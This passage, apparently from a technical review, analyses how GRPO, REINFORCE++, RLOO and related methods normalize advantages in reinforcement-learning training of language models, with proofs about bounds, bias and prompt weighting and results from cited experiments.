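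The shift is much smaller at a realistic group size. Bay and Yearick simulated 150 training steps on 6,000 prompts, using groups of eight and starting solve rates drawn from Big-Math. Extreme prompts contributed 14.3% of the gradient under mean-centring and 17.0% under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation raised their share by about a fifth, while the large-group formula predicts nearly four fifths. Most runs use groups of about eight, so the simulated figures are a better guide to practice.

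Unanimous groups have a larger effect on this dataset. At a group size of eight, the formula gives 44% of groups as unanimous, and drawing groups directly from the 64 recorded attempts gives 43%. At a group size of 64, the formula still gives 17%. Bay and Yearick describe the 11.2% of problems with recorded solve rates of exactly 0 or 1 as unanimous at every group size. This somewhat overstates the minimum share of unanimous groups, because 64 attempts can't distinguish a solve rate of 0 from one of 0.01, which produces 64 failures in a row about half the time.

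Both calculations assume that g₊ − g₋ has the same length on every prompt. The simulation guarantees this by giving each prompt its own one-parameter model. A language model shares its parameters among all prompts, and the length of g₊ − g₋ may vary with difficulty. The simulation therefore checks the algebra over the course of training, but the 17.0% figure is not a measurement from a language model. Bay and Yearick name a full training run that logs these quantities as the next test. The calculations don't show whether the extra weight improves the trained model or whether it counts as bias.

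### Standardized advantages cannot explode

Whatever the rewards, no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G−1) in size, even when the group's standard deviation is tiny.

The proof takes three steps. Suppose one response has advantage a. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the other G−1 add up to −a, and their squares add up to at least a²/(G−1), the value they reach when all are equal. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the average squared advantage 1, so all G squares add up to G. Hence

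a² + a²/(G−1) ≤ G, which gives a² ≤ G−1.

The limit is 2.65 for groups of 8, 3.87 for 16 and 7.94 for 64. A group with a single correct response reaches it, as prompt A does. If all responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero.

GRPO multiplies the differences between rewards by 1/s, so a smaller standard deviation s amplifies them more. With 0/1 rewards, this amplification is limited. The smallest standard deviation for a mixed group, one that contains both rewards, is √(G−1)/G, where G is the group size. Wei and colleagues give this as at least 0.24 for groups of up to 16. The largest is 0.5. In groups of 16, the amplification therefore lies between 2 and 4.1, so no mixed group gets more than about twice the amplification of another.

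### Continuous scores have no such limit

Reward-model scores for a prompt can be arbitrarily close together, so their standard deviation can be arbitrarily small. For example, three responses to one prompt might score 0, 0.5 and 1, while three responses to another score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.408 and 0.041. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Mean-centring alone gives −0.5, 0 and +0.5 in the first group and −0.05, 0 and +0.05 in the second.

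GRPO therefore trains equally strongly on both groups. If the gap of 0.1 in the second group is only noise in the scorer, GRPO trains on it as strongly as on the difference between a bad response and an excellent one. Scores of 0.4999, 0.5 and 0.5001 would still give nearly the same advantages, because dividing by their standard deviation amplifies the differences about 12,000 times. Only the constant δ limits this amplification.

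In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) train on rewards of this kind and turn off the division by each prompt's standard deviation. For tasks such as writing and following instructions, they combine three scores between 0 and 1: a checklist that a language model grades item by item, the same model's overall judgment, and automatic checks of requirements such as length. Each checklist item earns 0, 0.5 or 1.

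Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation can turn a small grading difference into a large advantage, a risk that mean-centring alone avoids. Suppose the checklist has ten equally weighted items, no automatic checks apply, and the overall judgment counts as much as the checklist. Eight responses get identical marks, except that the grader gives one of them "yes" instead of "part" on a single item, which raises its reward by 0.025. GRPO would give that response an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give the only correct answer among eight attempts at a mathematics problem. With mean-centring alone, the advantage would be +0.022.

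Wei and colleagues measured how much group standard deviations vary in two simulated control tasks with continuous rewards. In Pendulum the model learns to swing up and balance a pole, and in HalfCheetah it learns to make a jointed figure run. A starting position takes the place of a prompt, and a sequence of actions that of a response. Every 500 updates, the researchers ran 16 attempts from each of 512 starting positions and compared the 95th percentile of the group standard deviations with the 5th.

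In Pendulum with 25 actions per attempt, this ratio grew from 22 to 657 over training, and with five actions it reached about 300,000. In HalfCheetah, and in Pendulum with 200 actions, it stayed near 3. The same kind of reward can therefore produce a mild or extreme spread, depending on the task and the stage of training. When the spread is extreme, dividing by the standard deviation gives positions where the outcome barely varies as much weight as those where the model has the most to learn.

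A large spread did not always lower the final score. GRPO with the division scored within 0.003 of mean-centring, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every batch size in every setting except Pendulum with 25 actions, where it fell behind. The spread was far larger with five actions but did not lower the score, because that task was easy enough to learn from batches of four attempts. These experiments used small networks with two hidden layers and computed rewards with an exact formula. They show that continuous rewards can produce extreme reweighting, but they leave out the scorer noise that makes the same reweighting riskier with a reward model.

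## What the batch-wide mean and standard deviation do

GRPO reweights prompts because it divides each prompt's advantages by that prompt's own standard deviation. REINFORCE++ uses one standard deviation for the whole batch, so the division scales all prompts equally. The plain variant also replaces the group mean with the batch mean, which changes the sign of some advantages and makes the update depend on the difficulty of the prompts.

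### How difficulty gets into the advantage

Adding and subtracting the group mean r̄ splits plain REINFORCE++'s advantage into two parts:

(r − μ)/σ = (r − r̄)/σ + (r̄ − μ)/σ.

The first part compares a response with the other responses to its prompt. The second compares the prompt's average reward with the batch's, so it is the same for all the prompt's responses and high when the prompt is easy for the model. In the four-prompt batch, where μ is 0.625 and σ is 0.484, the parts are as follows.

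| Prompt (correct of 8) | Response part, correct / wrong | Prompt part | Advantage, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | +1.81 / −0.26 | −1.03 | +0.77 / −1.29 |
| B (4) | +1.03 / −1.03 | −0.26 | +0.77 / −1.29 |
| C (7) | +0.26 / −1.81 | +0.52 | +0.77 / −1.29 |
| D (8) | 0 / none | +0.77 | +0.77 / none |

The variance of the rewards splits in the same way. The total is 0.234. The average variance within the four groups is 0.117, and the variance of the four group means around 0.625 is also 0.117. Half of the squared advantage in this batch therefore comes from prompt difficulty rather than response quality. The even split is a coincidence. With 0/1 rewards and large groups, the share due to difficulty is the variance of the solve rates divided by p̄(1−p̄), where p̄ is their average. That share is one third if solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100% if the model either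 always or never solves each prompt.

The prompt part doesn't point the update in the wrong direction on average. A number that doesn't depend on the response contributes nothing to the expected gradient, by the baseline identity. The group mean depends slightly on each response because it includes that response's reward. In groups of eight, this dependence supplies one eighth of the expected gradient, the eighth that mean-centring alone leaves out.

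So half of the squared advantage contributes an eighth of the expected gradient, and most of the rest is noise. If ∇log π has about the same length for every response, the noise is roughly proportional to the mean squared advantage before scaling. On this batch, that is 0.234 with the batch mean and 0.153 with RLOO, which has the same expected gradient. Plain REINFORCE++ would therefore need about 1.5 times as many responses as RLOO for an equally precise update.

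The difference is clearest when every response in a group gets the same reward. The eight responses to D all get an advantage of +0.77, which raises their probability and lowers the total probability of all other responses. If the model always solves D, it has nothing to gain there and the update is pure noise. If its solve rate is 0.9, the update contains some information, since it favours correct responses over the wrong ones that the model didn't sample. GRPO gives all eight responses an advantage of zero in both cases.

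### One response per prompt

Plain REINFORCE++ needs only one response per prompt, so every prompt in a batch can be different. Hu and colleagues also recommend it when several rewards for one prompt are hard to get, for example when the program samples from live use.

The trade-off fits in one formula. For M prompts and N responses, the variance of the batch's gradient estimate is

B/M + W/N,

where B measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts and W is the noise that one response adds. Using one response per prompt makes M as large as possible, which reduces the first term. Using a group mean as the baseline lowers W, which reduces the second. With 1,024 responses, single sampling gives the lower variance than groups of eight if 7B is larger than the amount by which the group mean reduces W. A varied set of prompts raises B, so this argument is stronger for general chat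 than for a narrow set of mathematics problems. It is also an argument about prompt variety, which GRPO could get too by using more prompts and fewer responses to each.

The problem is worst in tasks with many failed or uninformative attempts, such as the tool-use training that Hu and colleagues stabilized by subtracting the group mean. Batch-wide normalization gives failed attempts a negative advantage whose size depends on the rest of the batch. Each failed response gets −1 if half the responses in the batch are correct, but −0.33 if only a tenth are.

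Batch-wide normalization removes the difference between 0/1 and −1/1 rewards, but a third reward value still has an effect. *C-GRPO* (2026) describes a scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a degenerate output, such as one with fewer than five tokens. If a group contains seven wrong answers and one degenerate output, subtracting the group mean gives the wrong answers an advantage of +0.125 and makes them more likely. Subtracting a batch mean of 0.6 would make all eight outputs less likely.

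### A retrieval model that barely trained

In one experiment, prompt difficulty almost completely dominated the advantages. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B to help a search engine by adding text to both queries and documents. The reward was NDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top. Some queries are hard whatever the model adds, so average rewards varied widely between prompts, while responses to the same prompt got similar scores. Under plain REINFORCE++, the responses to a prompt often all had positive advantages or all had negative ones.

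On the test collection NFCorpus with keyword search, the untrained model scored 0.363. Training with plain REINFORCE++ left the score at about 0.365, and the researchers' final rule raised it to 0.403. With dense search, which compares numerical representations of meaning, REINFORCE++ lowered the score from 0.371 to about 0.35, while with the final rule it rose to 0.384 instead.

GRPO also did worse than the final rule, for a different reason. The researchers estimated each reward by sampling combinations of query and document versions, which left sampling noise with a variance of about 0.00001. When all responses to a prompt were equally good, GRPO divided by the standard deviation of this noise and scaled it up into full-sized advantages.

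The final rule subtracts the group mean without dividing by a standard deviation, then rescales the advantages separately for queries, relevant documents and irrelevant documents. Without this rescaling, mean-centring also performed poorly, because irrelevant documents made up most of the batch. The researchers did not test REINFORCE++ with baseline, which would give the prompts the same relative weights as mean-centring without rescaling. The comparison covers one model, one collection and at most 300 training steps, but it is a clear case of the failure expected from the variance split.

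### One divisor for every prompt

In REINFORCE++ with baseline, the group mean has already removed the prompt part, so only the batch standard deviation, c, remains to be explained. With 0/1 rewards, c² is the average of s² over the prompts in the batch. A prompt's update is

(s²/c)(g₊ − g₋),

which is mean-centring's update multiplied by 1/c. Because c is the same for all prompts, REINFORCE++ with baseline weights them exactly as mean-centring alone does. It is equivalent to Dr. GRPO with a step size that changes from batch to batch. The equivalence assumes that both methods average the loss over tokens in the same way, that the statistics count each response once, and that there is no KL penalty.

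*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, gives the corresponding result for any kind of reward. Under batch scaling, the sum of a group's squared advantages is proportional to its share of the reward variance. Under GRPO, the sum is the same for every group whose rewards aren't all equal. In the four-prompt batch, the sums for A, B, C and D are 7.5, 17.1, 7.5 and 0 with the baseline variant, and 8, 8, 8 and 0 with GRPO.

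A shared divisor limits the effect of small, noisy differences. If scorer noise makes the rewards for one prompt's responses differ by about 0.003, and the divisor c is 0.1, their advantages are about 0.03. GRPO would make them about 1. The noise in the retrieval study would have done little harm with a shared divisor.

Dividing every advantage by the same number does not balance prompts with different numbers of responses. *C-GRPO* uses groups of varying size and divides by the batch standard deviation, with the stated aim of stopping large groups from dominating. A group of 16 still adds twice as many terms to the loss as a group of eight, and only averaging within each group first would even them out.

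Batch-wide normalization doesn't always keep advantages small either. *TRiMS* (2026) trains a model to reason briefly by cutting off long responses, which leaves many groups with only one correct response. To avoid what it calls excessive amplification, it uses the same rule as ms-swift's batch setting for GRPO and divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards across the batch. Groups with one success then weigh less relative to evenly split groups. But suppose that in a batch of 128 prompts with eight responses each, eight prompts have one correct response and the other 120 have none. GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of +2.65. The standard deviation of the raw rewards is 0.088, so *TRiMS* gives each one +9.9, and REINFORCE++ with baseline gives +10.6.

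### The step size grows as rewards become uniform

The batch standard deviation shrinks when all or nearly all responses in most groups get the same reward, whether the model is failing or succeeding. If every prompt has the same solve rate p and groups have eight responses, the factor 1/c is about 2.1 at p = 0.5, 4.9 at 0.95 and 10.7 at 0.99. Under mean-centring alone, a prompt's update is proportional to p(1−p) if the length of g₊ − g₋ stays the same, so it shrinks by a factor of 25 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Batch-wide normalization offsets a factor of five, so the update shrinks only to a fifth.

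Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) argue in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that normalization has a fundamental flaw. As the model approaches the best it can do, its advantages should fall towards zero so that training stops changing it, but normalization rescales whatever remains, including noise. They tested this with a PPO-style method that has a critic and samples one response per prompt. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so that it would get close to a perfect reward.

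With normalization, the size of the advantages grew during training. Without it, the training reward was comparable and the score on AIME 2025, a held-out competition, was higher. When the researchers repeated the comparison on about 40,000 problems, removing normalization gave only modest gains, which they attribute to training that had not yet converged. These results are consistent with the arithmetic, but they come from a method with a critic. The comparison is also only between normalization and no normalization, so it doesn't show whether a batch or a group standard deviation is better.

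They also point out that subtracting the batch mean can turn a small positive advantage negative. Plain REINFORCE++ similarly gives a good response to a hard prompt a negative advantage if its score is below the batch mean. In the baseline variant, the centred rewards average zero across responses, so a sign can change only because the batch mean is taken over tokens, which gives longer responses more weight.

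### How far Adam cancels the factor

Adam, the usual optimizer, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the step doesn't change. If 1/c stayed the same throughout training, batch normalization would have almost no effect on the reward part of the update.

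But 1/c changes, and Adam adapts slowly. With the common setting of 0.999, its average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. If the factor doubles late in a long run and the gradients otherwise keep their size, Adam's steps are still 1.76 times as large as before after 100 steps, and 1.17 times as large after 1,000. Adam adjusts faster early in a run because it has less history. If the factor doubles halfway through a run of 200 steps, the steps at the end are about 1.25 times as large as they would have been. A sudden change in solve rates therefore matters more than a gradual one. Many recipes also shorten any gradient above a maximum length, which removes the factor directly when the limit applies.

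Adam can't cancel changes in the relative weights of loss terms. If the KL penalty is a separate term, its gradient doesn't grow with 1/c. When 1/c rises from 2.1 to 10.7, the penalty's weight relative to a given reward difference falls to about a fifth. Comparing REINFORCE++ with baseline to Dr. GRPO at the same β therefore also compares two effective penalty strengths.

### Outliers and mixed rewards

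The earlier proof that no advantage in a group can exceed √(G−1) also applies to a batch of N responses, with a limit of √(N−1). This raises the limit from 2.65 for a group of eight to 32 for a batch of 1,024. Plain REINFORCE++ reaches 32 when one response in the batch is correct and all others are wrong. With groups of eight, the baseline variant reaches 30 in the same case.

Hu and colleagues say that large batches make normalization robust to outliers, because the mean and standard deviation settle to constants. This is true when extreme rewards are rare and not too large, but one very large reward can affect the whole batch. If 1,023 reward-model scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining score is 100, the batch standard deviation is 3.3. The outlier gets an advantage of about 30, and all other advantages shrink to less than a third of their size. Under GRPO,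 the outlier would affect only its own group, and its advantage couldn't exceed 2.65. Hu and colleagues also list clipping rewards to a fixed range as an implementation step, which would limit the damage.

A batch that mixes tasks can have the same problem permanently. Suppose half the responses answer mathematics problems, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and half of these answers are correct. The other half answer chat prompts, where a reward model's scores average 5 on every prompt with a standard deviation of 2. The batch mean is 2.75 and the standard deviation is 2.68. Plain REINFORCE++ gives a correct mathematics answer an advantage of −0.65 and a wrong one −1.03, so it pushes down the probability of both. It gives a chat response with a below-average score of 3 an advantage of +0.09.

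Subtracting the group mean corrects the signs of the advantages but leaves differences in scale between tasks. If the solve rate is 0.5 on every mathematics problem, mathematics accounts for only about 6% of the squared advantage in the baseline variant, because its rewards vary less than the chat scores. GRPO avoids this problem because its advantages don't change when all of a prompt's rewards are multiplied by a positive constant. Normalizing each task separately would keep most of this benefit without giving every prompt its own divisor.

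### What counts as the batch

Hu and colleagues credit global advantage normalization to *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), in which Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated movement tasks while varying over 50 design choices. They normalized over each minibatch, not the whole batch, by subtracting the mean advantage and dividing by the standard deviation. They left normalization off in their default settings and found that it made little difference to performance. Their agents also had critics, which had already removed much of the difference between easy and hard situations, so the closest parallel is REINFORCE++ with baseline, not the plain variant. The study shows that the technique was already common in PPO, but it offers little evidence that normalization helps.

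The choice between batch and minibatch statistics matters when correct answers are rare. With one response per prompt and a solve rate of 0.05, the standard deviation of a batch of 1,024 is typically off by about 7%. In a minibatch of 64, the typical error is about 27%, and about 4% of minibatches contain no correct response, which makes all their advantages zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this noise as one reason why PPO often trains more stably with large batches. Each minibatch also has its own divisor, so responses with the same reward can get different advantages within one step.

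*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, found that with 8,192 responses per batch, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse on mathematics when the developers split the batch into more than two minibatches. Using more minibatches also means taking more optimizer steps, each on less data, so the result can't be attributed to normalization.

Hu and colleagues, who ran their experiments on OpenRLHF, compute the mean and standard deviation over all N responses. Qi and colleagues started from a verl recipe that normalizes over each batch before the policy update. Their runs then split the 1,024 responses into four minibatches of 256. When several GPUs share a batch, the program must combine their sums before computing the mean and standard deviation. If each GPU used only its own responses, 16 GPUs would turn a batch of 1,024 into 16 batches of 64. With one prompt per GPU,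 the baseline variant would become GRPO.

Libraries can also compute the mean and standard deviation over tokens instead of responses, as verl does. The REINFORCE++ paper's main formula gives every token an advantage, but an appendix says that every token except the last has an advantage of 0. Taken literally, this would train the model only on the last token of each response. The appendix probably describes the reward, which arrives at the last token, before the program credits it to the earlier ones.

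### Between the group and the batch

Li and colleagues compute the standard deviation over several prompts at a time, rather than over one prompt or the whole batch. They sort images by visual complexity into three bins, which hold the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter, and they form a second set of bins from the model's confidence. They still subtract the group mean from each response's reward, but they divide by the standard deviation of all raw rewards in its bin. With one prompt per bin this is GRPO, and with a single bin it is the rule in *TRiMS*.

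Li and colleagues want less weight on extreme prompts, but binning can increase it. If we sorted the four-prompt batch by solve rate, A and B would share one bin and C and D the other. The second bin would have 15 correct responses out of 16 and, by their formula, a standard deviation of 0.25. The wrong response to C would get −3.5, against −2.5 under GRPO with the same formula, because D's responses are all correct and lower the shared standard deviation. Li and colleagues sort by image and confidence, not by solve rate, so their bins are probably more mixed. They report an average improvement of 11.3% after training on 2,100 geometry problems, but their final rule also includes GRPO's own advantage, so the gain can't be attributed to shared divisors alone.

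Another intermediate scheme addresses responses with several rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, explains that if the rewards are added before normalizing, the one with the highest variance can dominate. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem. Suppose two responses to a prompt can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. Totals of 0 and 1 give the same GRPO advantages as totals of 0 and 2 (−0.71 and +0.71), although the second response is better when it earns 2.

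GDPO standardizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalizes the sums over the batch. Before the batch step, a group with totals of 0 and 1 gets ±0.71, and a group with totals of 0 and 2 gets ±1.41. GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction. The GDPO paper claims that the method would assign non-zero advantages to three responses that all total 1, two because they are correct and the third because it has the right format. But the two standardized rewards are exact opposites in this case, so they add up to zero.

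In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy with 76.3% of responses in the correct format, and GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%. Mean-centring alone reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its responses had the correct format. This is probably because groups whose responses differed only in format had small centred rewards, and groups that differed in correctness outweighed them. GRPO brings both kinds of group to the same scale by dividing by each group's standard deviation. REINFORCE++ with baseline would have the same imbalance, since it uses the same relative weights as mean-centring.

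With a 4,000-token limit on mathematics answers, GDPO also did better than GRPO on AIME problems. After GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% and exceeded the limit in 6.5% of responses, compared with 23.1% and 10.8% after GRPO. Before training, it scored 29.8% but exceeded the limit in 91.5% of responses, so GDPO shortened its answers with almost no change in accuracy.

GDPO's last step normalizes the advantages over the batch. The advantages in each group already add up to zero, so this step only divides them all by the same number. Some runs failed to converge without it, which suggests that this common factor matters in practice even with Adam. However, the paper doesn't report how often this happened, and in its set-up the factor also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

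## The argument that per-prompt normalization is biased

Hu and colleagues base their theoretical case against GRPO on a theorem in an appendix, which states that GRPO's advantage is biased at every group size. The theorem holds for the rewards it assumes, but by the same test REINFORCE++ is biased too. An estimate is biased if its average differs from the true quantity, so whether a method is biased depends on which quantity it is meant to estimate. That could be the value of each response's advantage, the direction of the update from one prompt, or the objective that the updates from all prompts together improve.

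### The theorem and its proof

The proof treats the rewards for one prompt as a constant plus noise:

rᵢ = m + εᵢ, for i = 1, …, G.

Here m is the model's average reward on the prompt, and the εᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The true advantage of response i is εᵢ, the amount by which it beats the average. GRPO doesn't know m or τ, so it uses the group's mean and standard deviation s instead. The constant m cancels, which leaves

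Aᵢ = (εᵢ − ε̄)/s,

where ε̄ is the average noise in the group. The theorem states that E[Aᵢ | εᵢ] ≠ εᵢ for every group size from two up. In words, if we fix one response and average over everything the other responses might have been, GRPO's advantage does not equal the true one.

The proof starts with the numerator. The group mean includes response i, so subtracting it removes part of that response's own advantage. On average (1 − 1/G)εᵢ remains, which is 87.5% of the true value in groups of eight.

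The proof then shows that the denominator depends on the same response:

E[s² | εᵢ] = ((G−1)²/G²) τ² + ((G−1)/G²) εᵢ².

With τ = 1 and groups of eight, the expected variance is 0.77 if response i is average and 1.20 if it is two standard deviations above average, so an exceptional response tends to raise its own divisor, s. Hu and colleagues combine this with an approximation of 1/s by the first terms of its Taylor series, and conclude that the average of 1/s varies with εᵢ.

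They split Aᵢ into a term with εᵢ and a term with the other responses' noise. They set the average of the second term to zero, because the noise is symmetric around zero and 1/s is always positive. This leaves (1 − 1/G) εᵢ E[1/s | εᵢ], which could equal εᵢ for every εᵢ only if the average of 1/s didn't depend on εᵢ, but it does.

Setting the second term to zero is a mistake. Suppose response i is better than average. When the other responses are also good, their rewards are closer to that of response i, so s is smaller and 1/s is larger. Positive noise in the other rewards therefore gets more weight than negative noise, and the term does not average to zero. The argument fails entirely for groups of two, because the two rewards can be so close together that the average of 1/s is infinite.

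The conclusion still holds, by a shorter proof. A GRPO advantage cannot exceed √(G−1) in size, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. The average advantage must therefore be smaller than εᵢ whenever εᵢ exceeds √(G−1).

In groups of two, per-prompt normalization always gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1. A response's expected advantage is therefore 2Φ(εᵢ/τ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. With τ = 1, a response one standard deviation above average has an expected advantage of 0.68, and one three standard deviations above has 0.997. Because of the bias, the second response gets only about 1.5 times the expected advantage of the first, though it is three times as far above average.

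### Does a large batch remove the bias?

Hu and colleagues also argue for normalizing over the batch. As the number of rewards grows, the standard deviation approaches the constant τ and the shrinkage in the numerator disappears. The formula for E[s² | εᵢ] supports this, since the coefficient of εᵢ² falls from 0.109 with eight rewards to 0.001 with 1,024, so a response has almost no effect on its own divisor. In August 2025 they called the batch-normalized estimate unbiased, but by November they called it "effectively unbiased", with a bias that vanishes as the batch grows.

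The later wording is more accurate, but the argument still has three gaps. First, the limit is εᵢ/τ rather than εᵢ, so by the theorem's criterion a batch-normalized advantage is biased at any batch size unless τ is 1. No standardized advantage can meet this criterion in general, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the true advantage by ten but leaves the standardized one unchanged.

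The argument also assumes that all the rewards share one constant m. That is true within a group, but a batch contains many prompts with different average rewards, so plain REINFORCE++ gives some responses an advantage with the wrong sign. In the earlier batch of mathematics and chat prompts, a correct answer got −0.65 and a below-average chat response got +0.09, and a larger batch doesn't change either number.

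REINFORCE++ with baseline avoids these wrong signs by subtracting the group mean, but this introduces the factor 1 − 1/G. The factor depends only on G, the number of responses per prompt, so with eight responses it is 0.875 regardless of how many prompts are in the batch.

None of this makes batch normalization a bad rule, since a common factor changes only the length of the step and a per-prompt offset adds only noise. The criterion is flawed because it treats a harmless factor as a fault. Wei and colleagues make the same point about mean-centring. The expected gradient under mean-centring is (1 − 1/G) times the true one, so with groups of eight, a squared-error measure includes a squared bias of 1/64 of the true gradient's squared length, even though the average update points in exactly the right direction.

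RLOO passes even the strict test, because its baseline leaves out the response's own reward, so E[Aᵢ | εᵢ] = εᵢ for any group of two or more. The proof by Hu and colleagues is therefore not an objection to RLOO. They group RLOO with GRPO as methods that take a baseline and a standard deviation from a small group, but the formula they give for RLOO contains no standard deviation.

### The direction of the update from one prompt

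With 0/1 rewards, the expected GRPO update from a single prompt points exactly along the gradient of its solve rate p. To see why, write f(r) for the average advantage of a response with reward r, averaged over everything else in the batch. The other responses are independent of this one, and the advantage depends only on rewards, so f is well defined. The response's average contribution to the update is

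E[f(r) ∇log π(y|x)] = f(1) Σ ∇π(y|x) + f(0) Σ ∇π(y|x)

= f(1) ∇p + f(0) ∇(1−p) = [f(1) − f(0)] ∇p,

where the sum after f(1) runs over the correct responses and the sum after f(0) over the wrong ones. A correct response never gets a negative advantage under GRPO and a wrong one never gets a positive one, so the factor f(1) − f(0) is positive whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Dividing by s can make the step longer or shorter, but it cannot turn it.

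*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for groups of two or more and uses it to choose training problems. It computes the GRPO gradient for each candidate problem and measures its cosine similarity to the average gradient on a small set of trusted validation problems. It uses cosine similarity because that ignores the gradient's length, which normalization distorts. But the guarantee covers each problem separately. The average over the validation problems still contains GRPO's unequal weights, so its direction differs somewhat from that of the gradient of validation accuracy.

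The derivation applies to any rule that computes advantages from 0/1 rewards alone, and the rules differ only in the factor f(1) − f(0). This factor is 1 for RLOO and 1 − 1/G for mean-centring. For GRPO it is the weight calculated earlier, which in groups of eight is 1.86 at a solve rate of 0.5 and 2.47 at 0.05. For either version of REINFORCE++, it is nearly the same for every prompt in a large batch. With 0/1 rewards, GRPO's division therefore adds bias only by changing how heavily prompts are weighted relative to each other.

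In very small groups even this distortion disappears. With 0/1 rewards, a mixed group of two always has a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, exactly as in RLOO. The average advantage is then the true value, r − p, and the theorem's conclusion fails because the rewards are not Gaussian. In groups of three, every mixed group has a standard deviation of 0.471, so GRPO is mean-centring multiplied by 2.12. The division starts to weight prompts differently only at groups of four, and the distortion is larger in large groups than in groups of eight. The Gaussian model instead suggests using larger groups, because its bias shrinks as the group grows.

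The derivation requires the advantage to depend only on the reward. GRPO's original loss breaks this condition by averaging over each response's tokens. A correct response of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the weight of a correct response of 100 tokens, so the average update no longer points along ∇p. This error is unrelated to s. Hu and colleagues' stated objective for REINFORCE++ has the same error because it also divides by each response's length.

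### Continuous rewards can turn the update

With two possible rewards, f has only two values, so it can always be written as a straight line in r. With three or more, f can be nonlinear, in which case the expected update follows the gradient of a distorted reward. Yang and colleagues say that their result requires 0/1 rewards and that there is a counterexample when rewards can take other values.

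For example, suppose a model gives three responses to a prompt with probability 1/3 each, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 10, with an average of 3.67. The table shows the true advantage of each response and its average advantage under GRPO.

| Reward | True advantage | GRPO, groups of 2 | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.67 | −0.67 | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| 1 | −2.67 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.59 |
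| 10 | +6.33 | +0.67 | +1.28 | +1.41 |

In groups of two, GRPO uses only the ranking, so it treats the middle response as average although its reward is far below the mean. Suppose the model has a single parameter, and that raising it slightly moves 3 percentage points of probability from the middle response, 1 to the best and 2 to the worst. The average reward rises by 0.07. But the GRPO advantages weighted by these changes add up to −0.007, so on average GRPO lowers the parameter and the reward falls, whereas mean-centring would raise the parameter.

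In groups of eight, GRPO's expected update has the right sign again, and in the limit of large groups its advantages are proportional to the true ones. *SocialRL* (2026), a study of training models' social skills in multi-turn conversations, proves a more general result: GRPO's gradient, multiplied by the true standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, differs from the policy gradient by a term of order 1/G, where G is the group size. The proof assumes that this standard deviation is above zero and that the rewards are not too heavy-tailed. So for a single prompt, the error in the update's direction comes from small groups, and it matters most when a few rewards are far from the rest. The error also affects 0/1 tasks when the training code subtracts a KL penalty from the reward before normalizing, because the rewards are then no longer 0 or 1.

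### The objective over many prompts

A large group corrects the direction of the update on a single prompt, but each prompt's update is still divided by its own standard deviation. GRPO's expected update is therefore a weighted sum of ∇p over prompts, whereas the unweighted sum would raise the average solve rate fastest. With 0/1 rewards, each prompt's expected update is still the gradient of some increasing function of p at every group size, and in large groups this is the arcsine function of Thrampoulidis and colleagues. GRPO's update is thus a biased estimate of the gradient of the average solve rate, but an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that function summed over prompts.

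The size of the directional bias varies with the prompts. Wei and colleagues measure it by the cosine between an estimator's average gradient and the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Suppose half the prompts have a solve rate of 0.5 and half 0.05, and their gradients are perpendicular and equal in length. With GRPO's weights, the cosine is 0.99 in groups of eight and 0.93 in the large-group limit. If an update that helps the easier prompts hurts the harder ones almost as much, the gradients nearly cancel and the cosine can be far lower, even negative.

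For comparison, Wei and colleagues approximate the expected cosine of one batch's gradient as

cosine ≈ a/√(1 + ν/B),

where a is the cosine of the average gradient, B is the number of responses in the batch and ν is the noise scale, the variance of a single response's gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A larger batch shrinks the noise term but can't lift the result above a. If a is 0.99, noise costs as much as bias when B is about 50 times ν. In their two control tasks, GRPO without the division had a noise scale between 13 and 4,032, so this point would come at batches of roughly 650 to 200,000. The noise scale of a language model may lie outside that range. In one step of ordinary size, then, noise probably matters more than the bias from GRPO's weights. Over a long run the comparison is less favourable to GRPO, because noise averages out from step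 to step and a consistent tilt doesn't.

Dividing every advantage in the batch by the same number almost entirely avoids the bias, so the summed update still points along the gradient of the average reward. This is the strongest theoretical argument for REINFORCE++ with baseline, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. Mean-centring and RLOO don't divide the advantages at all, so they avoid the bias completely.

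The small remaining bias in REINFORCE++ arises because each group's rewards affect the shared divisor. In a batch of 128 prompts with the same mix of results as the four-prompt batch, changing one group from unanimous to evenly split increases the divisor by less than 1%. The effect is larger when successes are rare. If eight of the 128 groups contain one correct response each and the rest contain none, each of those eight groups makes the divisor about 7% larger than it would otherwise be. The bias still vanishes as the batch grows, but more slowly on hard tasks, because the number of mixed groups matters more than the number of responses.

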